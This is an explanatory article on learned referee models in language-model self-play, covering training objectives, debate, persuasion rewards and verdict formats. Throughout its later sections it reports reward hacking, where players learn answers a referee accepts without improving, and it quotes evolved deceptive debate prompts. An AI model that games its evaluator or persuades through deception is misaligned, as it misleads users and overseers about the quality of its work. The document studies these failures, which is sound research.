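# Learned model referees in open-ended language self-play

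## Self-play when no rule can name the winner

Self-play trains a program by making it compete against copies of itself, so that the opposition gets stronger whenever the program does. It is best known from board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, presents it as the first program to be both general and strong. The method depends on having rules that fix the result when a game ends. The match records in the original AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), end with indisputable scores such as 1-0.

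Computer code is nearly as easy to judge, since anyone can run a program and see what it does. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, sets itself coding tasks and checks its answers by running the code. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) calls such domains verifiable. An unverifiable domain has no single correct answer, and quality depends on human preference.

Persuasive essays and poems are unverifiable in this sense. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both, and asked readers which was better. Readers can have an opinion, but they can't look up the answer as they could look up who is president of the United States. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on language-model self-play and found it concentrated in verifiable domains, where answers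 are easier to check.

Usually a second model, the referee, reads what the players wrote and returns a verdict, which becomes their training reward. Researchers also call the referee a judge, an evaluator or a reward model. A player is any model being trained in the game, whether it writes, argues, criticises or sets the tasks.

### One round of the loop

Suppose each player is prompted to write a short essay on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The referee reads the essays and either scores each one or only picks the better one. A fixed formula converts this verdict into a reward. Before the next round, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the players' weights, the model's numerical parameters, to make texts like the well-rewarded ones more probable and texts like the others less probable.

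In symbols, let π stand for the players, or more exactly for the probabilities with which they produce texts. They produce an output y, the referee gives it J(y), and training looks for the π that makes the average verdict as high as possible:

maximise E[J(y)], with y drawn from π.

Let q(y) be the quality that the designers wanted, say how well the essay would inform and convince a careful reader. It appears nowhere in the formula, and nobody in the loop observes it. (Both J and q depend on the prompt too, and in a contest J also depends on what the opponent wrote. The shorthand leaves this out.)

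In chess, J and q are the same because being good at chess means winning. For an essay, they agree only as far as the referee's judgement is sound, and training raises J whether or not q rises too. Raising J without raising q is referee exploitation, a form of reward hacking.

In mathematics and code, researchers can hide the correct answers from both the players and the referee, train on J, and then use the answers to compute q. For essays, they can at best bring in a different judge, human or machine. Much of the cleanest evidence about learned referees therefore comes from tasks that did not strictly need one.

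### Turning verdicts into weight updates

Developers build many referees out of comparisons. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one that a person, or another model, chose. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that the first beats the second at

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

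If one essay scores 2 and another scores 1, the first should win about 73% of comparisons between them. With a gap of 3 points, it should win about 95%. Training adjusts the referee's weights so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Lambert points out that only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

Most recipes also charge the players for moving away from the model they started as. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples texts from the current player and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under that player than under the starting model. With π₀ for the starting model and β for the price, the objective becomes

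maximise E[J(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only on texts like those it learned from, and without some restraint the player can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible player under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by e^(J(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model produces two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained player produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.2. But the penalty contains no information about q, and in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it produced no measurable improvement in true quality at a given distance from the starting model.

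Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by inverting that formula. If the best player is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the ratio between a player's probability for a text and the starting model's probability gives the reward that the player implicitly maximises. Putting these ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the player directly on pairs, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is stronger when the player's current ratios rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human choices collected in advance. In self-play, the players write both outputs and the referee picks the winner, so the referee's mistakes still directly affect the player's weights.

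*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses scores instead of pairs. The player writes several outputs for one prompt and the referee scores them all. Each output's advantage, the number that drives the update, is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The algorithm makes the last output more probable and the first less probable, and the middle two don't affect the update.

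When the referee is fallible, the division can amplify its noise. Scores of 4.00, 4.05, 4.05 and 4.10 yield exactly the same advantages, so a small difference that may be only noise changes the weights as much as a large one. Lambert describes a variant that leaves the division out. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* had learned from solutions that a rule had marked right or wrong. GRPO's arithmetic is the same for essays, but the scores may not be as reliable.

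In best-of-N selection, the player writes N outputs and the one the referee scores highest goes forward, with no change to the player's weights. (Fine-tuning the player on such winners is rejection sampling.) Selection still moves the results away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). This bound is about 0.6 for four samples, 1.8 for sixteen and 3.6 for a hundred, so best-of-N is a fairly gentle way to see what a referee rewards without training against it first. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) think reward optimisation resembles choosing from a series of random draws using only noisy comparisons, where past a certain point the noise cancels the benefit of searching further.

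### Four arrangements of players and referee

Solo judging is the simplest setup. One player writes a text and the referee scores it, with no opponent. The debate literature calls a close variant "consultancy". Calling solo judging "self-play" stretches the term slightly, since the player competes only with its own other attempts.

In debate, two players argue before the referee, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The referee sees a claim with the best attack the opponent could make on it. This should make a weak referee harder to fool, provided the attacks are honest or at least checkable.

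Self-play can also pit a task-setter, which writes prompts, against a solver, which answers them. The setter earns more reward when the solver's answers score badly. This produces increasingly difficult tasks without a human-written collection. The setter's reward needs limits, however, because impossible or garbled tasks also lead to bad answers. Chu and colleagues, for example, deduct reward for repetitive tasks and penalise malformed ones.

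When a generator is trained against a discriminator, the discriminator is both referee and opponent. It learns to tell the generator's texts from reference texts, such as human writing, and the generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its text for a reference text. J then measures resemblance to the reference texts, and it changes as the discriminator learns. This method comes from generative adversarial networks, which are best known for producing images. Self-play fine-tuning, a 2024 method that compares a language model's responses with reference responses from its fine-tuning data, is closely related.

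### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for supervising systems whose answers are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two players receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. Each player trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

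"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one player has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. The hope is that strong players, each looking for the other's weakest point, will make that line representative of the whole tree of arguments they could have had.

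Go works the same way, but without a human judge. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can watch two copies play on to the end and count the score. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge. They support the analogy with a theorem about a judge limited to fast computation. By inspecting one player's answer, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. By watching two perfect players debate, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The result depends on the players being perfect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later observed that the honest player might need exponentially many steps of simulation, and designed protocols that require far fewer.

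Irving and colleagues treated the learned referee almost as an afterthought. Because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and having it judge most debates. They expected this model to need less ability than the players because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

*AI Safety via Debate* reports only one machine experiment, and it involved no language. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small network already trained to recognise digits from random pixels and then kept fixed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest player name a digit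 in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. The successful lies were concentrated among digits the judge easily confused, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

This is decent evidence that opposition between players can get better verdicts out of a weak, fixed referee. The result applies only partly to essays, because sentences can be false, unlike pixels, and because the players weren't trained but searched for moves directly against the judge. Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges might just stick to their existing beliefs, and a model that predicts human verdicts would presumably reproduce that bias.

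### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a task-setter against a solver on open-ended instructions. A single small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both parts, and a special prompt turns it into the task-setter, which they call the Challenger. In each iteration the Challenger writes a batch of queries and the Solver writes several answers to each. A fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores every answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average for its query. A query's advantage is the average over all queries minus that query's own average. In a batch of two queries whose answers average 0.8 and 0.2, the Challenger receives −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second, so it gradually shifts towards writing queries like the second.

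Bradley–Terry scores are designed to compare answers to the same query. The Solver's reward uses them this way, but the Challenger's reward compares averages across different queries. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a set of scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The scores of a referee trained on pairs may be roughly comparable across prompts in practice, but nothing in the training loss enforces this. A low average could therefore mean that the query is hard or that the referee happens to give low scores on that topic.

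The queries became stranger as training went on. After 500 iterations, the Challenger generated a query about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated one requesting a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's published answer gives the pressure at that depth as roughly 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is about eleven times. Only the referee could catch this error, because the loop had no rule that could detect it.

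Some runs degenerated completely. With an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project as referee, the Solver began answering most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the starting model grade each exchange from 0 to 7 on clarity and helpfulness, and added that grade to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

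Language Self-Play measured progress on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions, using GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with those of the untrained Llama. The untrained model would have a win rate of one third against itself, because ties count separately. Self-play reached 40.6%, against 40.9% for ordinary GRPO on an existing instruction dataset. When self-play started from that GRPO model instead, the win rate rose to 43.1%, with a large gain on conversational prompts and a loss on another group of chatbot-style queries. Self-play from the same GRPO model without the added quality grade ended at 40.0%.

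So the players improved according to a model that had not trained them, which is stronger evidence than a rising J alone. Still, GPT-4o is another language model and may favour the same kinds of answers as the referee. The benchmark also seems to have influenced the choice of referee. Kuba and colleagues mention in a footnote that under the OpenAssistant model rewards went up while AlpacaEval scores did not, and that Skywork proved much more reliable. Choosing a referee this way is sensible, but it relies on an outside check that a new open-ended task may not have. Kuba and colleagues also accept that, without ground truth, the quality of the reward model's judgement limits how good the players can become. Chu and colleagues give this limit as the reason to train the referee along with the players.

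## Setting up the game and the form of the verdict

Besides choosing a referee, the designers have to decide what counts as winning, what text to give the referee, and how to turn its verdict into a number. For the essay on charging drivers, winning could mean changing the reader's mind, helping the reader reach a correct conclusion, or writing a better essay than a rival. These goals overlap, but training on one can make a player worse at another.

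### Winning by persuasion or by truth

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran the same debate tournament under two definitions of winning. For each of a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions, they kept the right answer and one wrong answer, and had two copies of a Qwen2.5 model each argue for one. The debaters could read the source text, but the judge, another copy of the model, saw only their exchange.

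The tournament evolved the strategies in the debaters' prompts and left the model weights unchanged. It started with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were as short as "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the worse half of each family was dropped and a model wrote new variants of the survivors. Under the persuasion rule, which needs no answer key, a strategy earned a chess-style Elo rating by winning debates, whichever answer it defended. Under the truth rule, strategies worked in pairs, and a pair's rating rose when the judge picked the correct answer.

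Reedi and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new ones. Persuasion gave the smaller gap in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and question count. The two rules differed most, by 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) with three questions. Its gap was 11.67% under the truth rule and −2.27% under persuasion. With 100 questions, the same model's gaps were 0.22% and −0.37%, and at 32 billion parameters the truth rule did slightly better.

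With only three questions for selection and three for testing, one unusually easy test question can create a gap by itself. The confidence intervals don't help much with this, because they come from resampling the 15 best strategies, not the questions. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, although persuasion often matched or beat the truth rule on new questions.

The more useful finding for self-play is that strategies with higher persuasion ratings also tended to lead the judge to the right answer (a correlation of 0.89 in one condition). Part of this correlation may come from a family of strategies that the tournament deliberately kept inept as a control. In another condition, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations. The published examples of evolved deceptive prompts tell the debater to pose as the leading authority and to claim that most experts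 agree. With an answer key, we can measure how often the judge was right despite such tactics, but the essay on charging drivers has none.

### Rewarding a change of mind

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) rewards a persuader for changing a listener's position, which a debate verdict does not measure. A frozen model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plays the listener. It rates its position on a controversial claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), reads the persuader's message, and rates its position again. The reward is the second rating minus the first, so moving the listener from 3 to 5 earns 2 points.

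Because the listener's first position is subtracted, the persuader gets no credit for a listener who already agreed. The subtraction also makes the largest possible reward depend on where the listener starts, since one who starts at 2 can move up five points and one who starts at 6 can move up only one. The reward does not depend on whether the claim is true.

Cheng and You trained a small persuader, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,700 claims. With three rounds of messages, training raised its average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a single message, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Some of the improvement carried over to listeners not used in training, so the persuader had learned more than how to persuade one particular listener. In the three-round setting, one of the two training algorithms raised the gain from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral-7B as listener, and from 0.80 to 0.86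 with Qwen2.5-7B. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. A single message from the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.21 points on average and did not move Llama at all.

The theory behind this reward, Bayesian persuasion, assumes a much less gullible listener, one who knows the persuader's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Such a listener's belief cannot move on average, so the persuader can gain only by choosing which beliefs cross a threshold. Suppose a judge starts 30% sure of guilt and convicts at 50%. A prosecutor can arrange the evidence so that the judge ends up at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four. The average belief is still 30%, but the conviction rate is 60%. A listener whose belief moves on average more than a point towards whatever claim it reads about is probably credulous. Cheng and You accept that language models only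 approximate the theory's rational listener.

Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers found the direction and size of the listener's changes of position reasonable. This suggests that the listener is plausible, but it doesn't show that the trained persuader would persuade people. Cheng and You report gains only with model listeners, and they cite earlier work in which model ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with human ones.

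One remedy is to train against several kinds of listener. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, turned trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games between a prosecutor and a simulated court. The court follows one of several equations for updating its belief in the defendant's guilt. Suppose it starts at 50% and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty:

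- A Bayesian court moves to 80%.
- A conservative court moves only part of the way. If it moves halfway, it ends at 65%.
- Grether's model raises the prior to a power α and the likelihood of the evidence to a power β. With α = 1 and β = 2, the court overreacts and ends at 94%.
- A motivated court clings harder to its starting belief the further the evidence would move it.
- An explanation-based court reacts more strongly when the pieces of evidence form a causal story.

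Prosecutors trained against a mixture of courts achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian ones, even with GPT-5-mini as the listener. Every listener was again a model, but the equations do have some support from human data. Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's model to the real verdicts of each court session and put the fitted values into prompts. With the stronger models, the simulated verdicts matched the historical ones roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often than with prompts that described a persona. Small models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the listener in the 2025 experiments, followed the equations poorly from prompts alone.

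### What the referee sees

In the persuasion tournament, the judge has less information than the players. Because it can't consult the text, its verdict has to rest on their arguments, but it also can't check false claims about what the text contains. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reversed this by giving the referee a source document that the player can't see. This should make the referee harder to mislead. For the essay on charging drivers, one could give the referee a traffic study and have the writer search for the figures.

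Designers can also reduce the influence of things that shouldn't count. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the player draft an outline before writing a long story, but removes the outline so that the referee compares only the finished texts. Reedi and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words because language-model judges tend to favour longer texts. They also played every match four times, so that each strategy defended both the right and the wrong answer and spoke both first and second. This balances out any preference for a side or a speaking order, but requires four times as many matches.

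### Four forms of verdict

Suppose the prompt is "Invite the neighbours to a street clean-up", and the player writes four drafts:

- A: "Street clean-up, Saturday at ten, by the post box. Bring gloves. We'll bring coffee."
- B: "Come and help clean the street on Saturday."
- C: "Dear neighbours, our wonderful community deserves a wonderful street, so join us this Saturday for an unforgettable morning of togetherness and pride!"
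- D: "A clean street is good for everyone."

The referee could give each draft a score out of ten, compare it with one other draft, check it against a list of criteria (a rubric), or mark it as good enough to send or not. The rubric here lists the day, the time, the place and what to bring. The table gives invented but plausible verdicts, with the GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Draft | Score | Comparison | Rubric | Good enough? |
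|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (+0.7) | beats B (+1.0) | 4 of 4 (+1.7) | yes (+0.6) |
| B | 7 (+0.2) | beats D (+1.0) | 1 of 4 (−0.3) | yes (+0.6) |
| C | 8 (+0.7) | loses to A (−1.0) | 1 of 4 (−0.3) | yes (+0.6) |
| D | 3 (−1.7) | loses to B (−1.0) | 0 of 4 (−1.0) | no (−1.7) |

A single score takes only one referee call per draft, but an 8 has no fixed meaning. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer comparisons. GRPO already solves part of the problem by subtracting the group's average, which removes the error if the referee marks every draft for one prompt two points too low. It can't remove errors that differ between drafts. In the example, C is long and warm enough to tie with A, although readers couldn't tell from it when or where to turn up.

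A comparison forces the referee to choose between A and C, but the result depends on which drafts happen to be paired. If C had been paired with D instead, it would have won and earned the same reward as A. With six drafts per prompt, as in *UniCreative*, even a perfect referee would mark the second-best draft as a loser one time in five. Comparing every pair removes this luck, but six drafts make 15 pairs, or 30 calls if the referee reads each pair in both orders to cancel any position bias. Comparisons also don't show whether the whole batch is bad, and in one mathematics study players exploited pairwise verdicts faster.

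The rubric clearly separates A from C because whoever wrote it chose to include a time and a place as criteria. If they had chosen warmth and community spirit instead, C would have ranked first. A rubric therefore moves much of the judgement from reading the drafts to choosing the criteria. It doesn't remove the bias towards length, since a longer text has more chances to satisfy each criterion.

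A yes/no verdict needs one short answer per draft, but it treats A, B and C as equals. It also provides less training signal as the players improve, because the advantages are all zero when every draft for a prompt passes. With a 95% pass rate and six drafts per prompt, this happens about 74% of the time. The tournament judge preserves some of the signal by reporting the probability of each answer, so a win at 90% counts for more than one at 55%.

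### Comparisons and yes/no verdicts in creative writing

In *UniCreative*, a critic model first writes criteria for the prompt. For a wedding blessing, these were emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural fit and beauty of language. A judge then uses the criteria to choose the better of two texts. A text earns +2 if it beats another randomly chosen text for the same prompt and −2 if it loses. The judge stays frozen while the player trains.

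Wei and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the two texts in the judge's training data, which teaches it not to rely on position. Only showing the judge each pair in both orders would reveal when it still does. They also argue that comparisons discourage padding, but they needed length penalties because long stories tended to come out too short and short pieces too long. Another rule deducts 5 points for outlining a short piece or for not outlining a long one. A greeting that wins but contains an outline gets 2 − 5 = −3, which is worse than losing without one. The rule therefore determines whether the player writes an outline, and the judge's verdict matters only among texts that follow the rule.

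On LitBench, a set of paired stories, the judge agreed with the recorded preference 80.7% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best reward models that only output scores. The paper describes these preferences as expert annotations but also describes the test as agreement with proprietary language models, so it is unclear how far the 80.7% figure reflects human taste.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter player's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, from 77.1 to 82.4. It also raised the share of the player's short Chinese greetings rated "excellent" from 68.0% to 93.6%. Models graded both tests. The WritingBench grader writes criteria for each prompt, much like the training referee, and the training referee had been trained on preferences from the same greetings dataset. The gains could therefore be judge-relative, meaning that they appear only under the training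 referee or referees like it.

Some of the same researchers had already tested a yes/no verdict in a study that included human raters. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings. One referee was a language model that answered 0 or 1. Its instructions came from a contest in which a generator wrote subtly bad greetings and the referee had to identify them, with labelled examples to correct its mistakes. The other was a Bradley–Terry reward model with continuous scores, trained on about 6,300 preference pairs.

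The human raters accepted 95.0% of greetings for popular occasions from the player trained on yes/no verdicts, and 94.6% from the one trained on continuous scores. For less common requests, the figures were 92.4% and 91.2%. But only the second player had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, without which training on continuous scores failed to converge. When both players started from the fine-tuned model, the one trained on continuous scores did better, with 94.6% against 93.0% for popular occasions and 91.2% against 90.2% for less common requests. This is some evidence that the yes/no referee could work with a weaker starting model. It doesn't show that yes/no verdicts are better in general, also because the two referees differed in much more than the form of their answer.

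A yes/no measure can hide differences that more detailed marks reveal. The player trained on yes/no verdicts and the one trained on continuous scores had nearly the same acceptance rate, but on a scale from 1 to 3, raters gave the first 2.65 for creativity and the second 2.42.

Yes/no verdicts also depend on where the referee sets its threshold. Wei and colleagues tested their referee on 2,000 greetings, labelled good or bad according to how often people clicked on and copied them. It accepted 97.7% of the good ones, but its published precision implies that it also accepted about 27% of the bad ones. They built a separate system to produce the preference pairs, in which one model listed a greeting's merits, another listed its faults, and a third decided. This system accepted nearly everything without the model that listed faults, and only 7.4% of the good greetings without the one that listed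 merits.

### A rubric from a frozen copy of the player

In *SCOPE*, one model serves as task-setter, solver and referee. The task-setter reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task that calls for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. The referee, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same article and writes the rubric. The solver, which doesn't see the article, searches for material and writes an answer. The referee then marks each criterion as met or not, and the rubric score is the share of criteria met.

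If g is the solver's average rubric score on a task, the task-setter's reward for difficulty is

1 − 2·|g − ½|.

In *SCOPE*, the task-setter earns a full point for a task on which the solver averages 0.5, half a point if the average is 0.75, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Unlike Language Self-Play, *SCOPE* therefore gives the task-setter no reason to write impossible tasks. The referee must also confirm that the task concerns the article and that the solver can identify the people or things the task mentions.

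After three iterations, the average score across eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by GPT-5.4-mini, rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. On the creative-writing benchmark, Qwen3-8B improved from 24.9 to 28.4, but fell to 21.0 when trained instead on about 9,000 curated prompts. Kwan and colleagues also tested short factual questions, on which Qwen3-8B rose from 54.0 to 61.8. GPT-5-mini graded the responses, but the questions have known answers, so grading them depends less on taste. However, they test fact-finding more than writing, and some of the improvement over the original model comes from learning to use the search tool over several turns.

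The referee tended to give long answers higher scores, so *SCOPE* multiplies the rubric score by a factor that shrinks once an answer passes a length limit. Without this penalty, Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and by the third iteration its benchmark average had fallen to 32.8, below its starting value. When *SCOPE* removed the checks on tasks instead, the task-setter drifted towards generic tasks that did not use the article, and the average ended at 37.4.

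Kwan and colleagues then varied the size of the model in each of the referee's two jobs, writing rubrics and grading answers. Graders from 4 to 32 billion parameters all produced averages between 41.5 and 42.2. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a 4-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion one raised it by only 0.5. The smallest writer's rubrics often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. Rubrics from the larger writers required dates, amounts and names, which even a small grader can check.

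This is good evidence that a weak rubric does more immediate damage than a weak grader, but the comparison covered only the solver's second iteration, which lasted 20 training steps. The runs without the length penalty or the task checks also showed no obvious problems at that stage and collapsed only in the third iteration. A solver might likewise need more than 20 steps to find a small grader's weaknesses.

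## How players learn to win approval without improving

Through training, players learn to exploit a referee's weaknesses without deliberately looking for them. In the tests on Chinese greetings, the yes/no referee accepted 97.7% of the good greetings (its true-positive rate) and about 27% of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). Its discrimination, the difference between these rates, was about 0.71. A referee that accepted everything or decided at random would score zero.

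The referee's discrimination of 0.71 is less reassuring than it sounds because its 27% false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of bad greeting. Suppose 20% of a player's drafts are good, 20% are polished but useless, and 60% are plainly bad, and the referee accepts all the polished but useless drafts and hardly any of the plainly bad ones. The player then trains on the accepted drafts until its output has the same mix of the three kinds as those drafts. Just under half its drafts are now good, about half are polished but useless, and 4% are plainly bad. The acceptance rate has risen from 41% to 95%. The referee hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate is now 93% because nearly all the remaining bad drafts are of the kind it always accepts.

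The share of good drafts also rose in this example, so a player can still improve under a fallible referee. But the improvement then stops, and in later rounds the share of polished but useless drafts rises slightly, because the referee accepts all of them and only 97.7% of the good ones. If the player can't write a good draft for some prompt at all, training can only reinforce the polished but useless one.

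### Which errors players find first

A flaw earns no reward if the player never produces it or the referee always rejects it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines a flaw's exposure as how often the player produces it multiplied by how often the referee accepts it. A flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers and that the referee accepts 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 rewards per 1,000 answers, while one that appears 50 times and that the referee accepts 30% of the time earns 15.

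Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a small Qwen2.5 model as the player and seven referees. The referees compared each answer with the correct one, but some still accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The player almost never wrote such things by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 of these flaws at different rates. In all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. Predicting that flaw from the false-positive rate alone would have been correct in only six of those runs.

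Exploitation occurred only on problems that the player rarely solved. This is because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the referee accepts one of eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.6. If it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is only about 0.6. On a hard problem, a fake answer is often the only one that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

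In several runs, one flaw spread first, and another that the referee accepted more often later replaced it. Once most answers in a group contain the first flaw, the group's average score is high, and only a type of answer that the referee accepts even more often can beat that average.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant flaws because they saw no exploitation within 300 steps without them. This is mildly encouraging for mathematics. In essays, though, the flaws to worry about are probably padding, flattery and confident, unsupported claims, which language models already produce often.

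*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this case by deliberately biasing the referee instead. The player, Qwen3-4B, learned to follow instructions or answer health questions. Its reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the player that earned a bonus for self-praise dropped from 42.8 to 36.1, while one trained without any bonus rose to 47.4.

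On the instruction-following task, the player began exploiting the favoured words around step 116, but began exploiting self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared less often. Training for quality therefore made the favoured words more common before the player learned to exploit them. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two combinations without exploitation, the player produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus, which fits the idea of exposure.

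### Self-play with a hidden answer key

The clearest measurement of referee exploitation in self-play comes from a July 2026 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3 models served as both player and referee. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then scored its own answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answers. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. The model then trained with DPO on pairs of answers to the same question, one that had passed and one that had failed.

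A separate program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new questions against the correct numbers. Neither the player nor the referee had access to this check or could influence it. Such a source of correct labels is called an anchor.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, the referee's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

To see how the two numbers can separate, let a be the accuracy, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The referee passes a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

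pass rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

gap = FPR · (1 − a) − (1 − TPR) · a.

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are correct but fail. FPR can't exceed 1, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong.

At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most 0.80. It rose from 0.52 to 0.74. To reach the starting pass rate of 0.72, the referee must have passed at least 65% of wrong answers, even if it passed every correct one. By the end, its discrimination was 0.06, which implies that it passed about 99% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones.

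Larger models did not escape. On a subset of 128 test questions, the results after self-play were:

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

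The largest model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it had fewer wrong answers to pass off as correct.

In a control run, the exact-match check replaced the referee's verdict as the reward. The inflation disappeared, so the referee's reward had caused it, not DPO alone. But accuracy still didn't rise within two short rounds, even with perfect rewards, so the flat accuracy in the main runs is weak evidence that the referee held the player back.

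The player apparently learned to write wrong answers that look right to language models in general, not only to its own referee. Llama and Gemma models also accepted many of its errors, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 accepted 77% of those that the 4-billion-parameter player had learned to get past its referee. When a Llama model supplied the reward instead, training still ended with a gap of about 0.40. A panel of models from three families, which all had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Using another model to confirm a gain is therefore risky.

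### How much depends on a weak player

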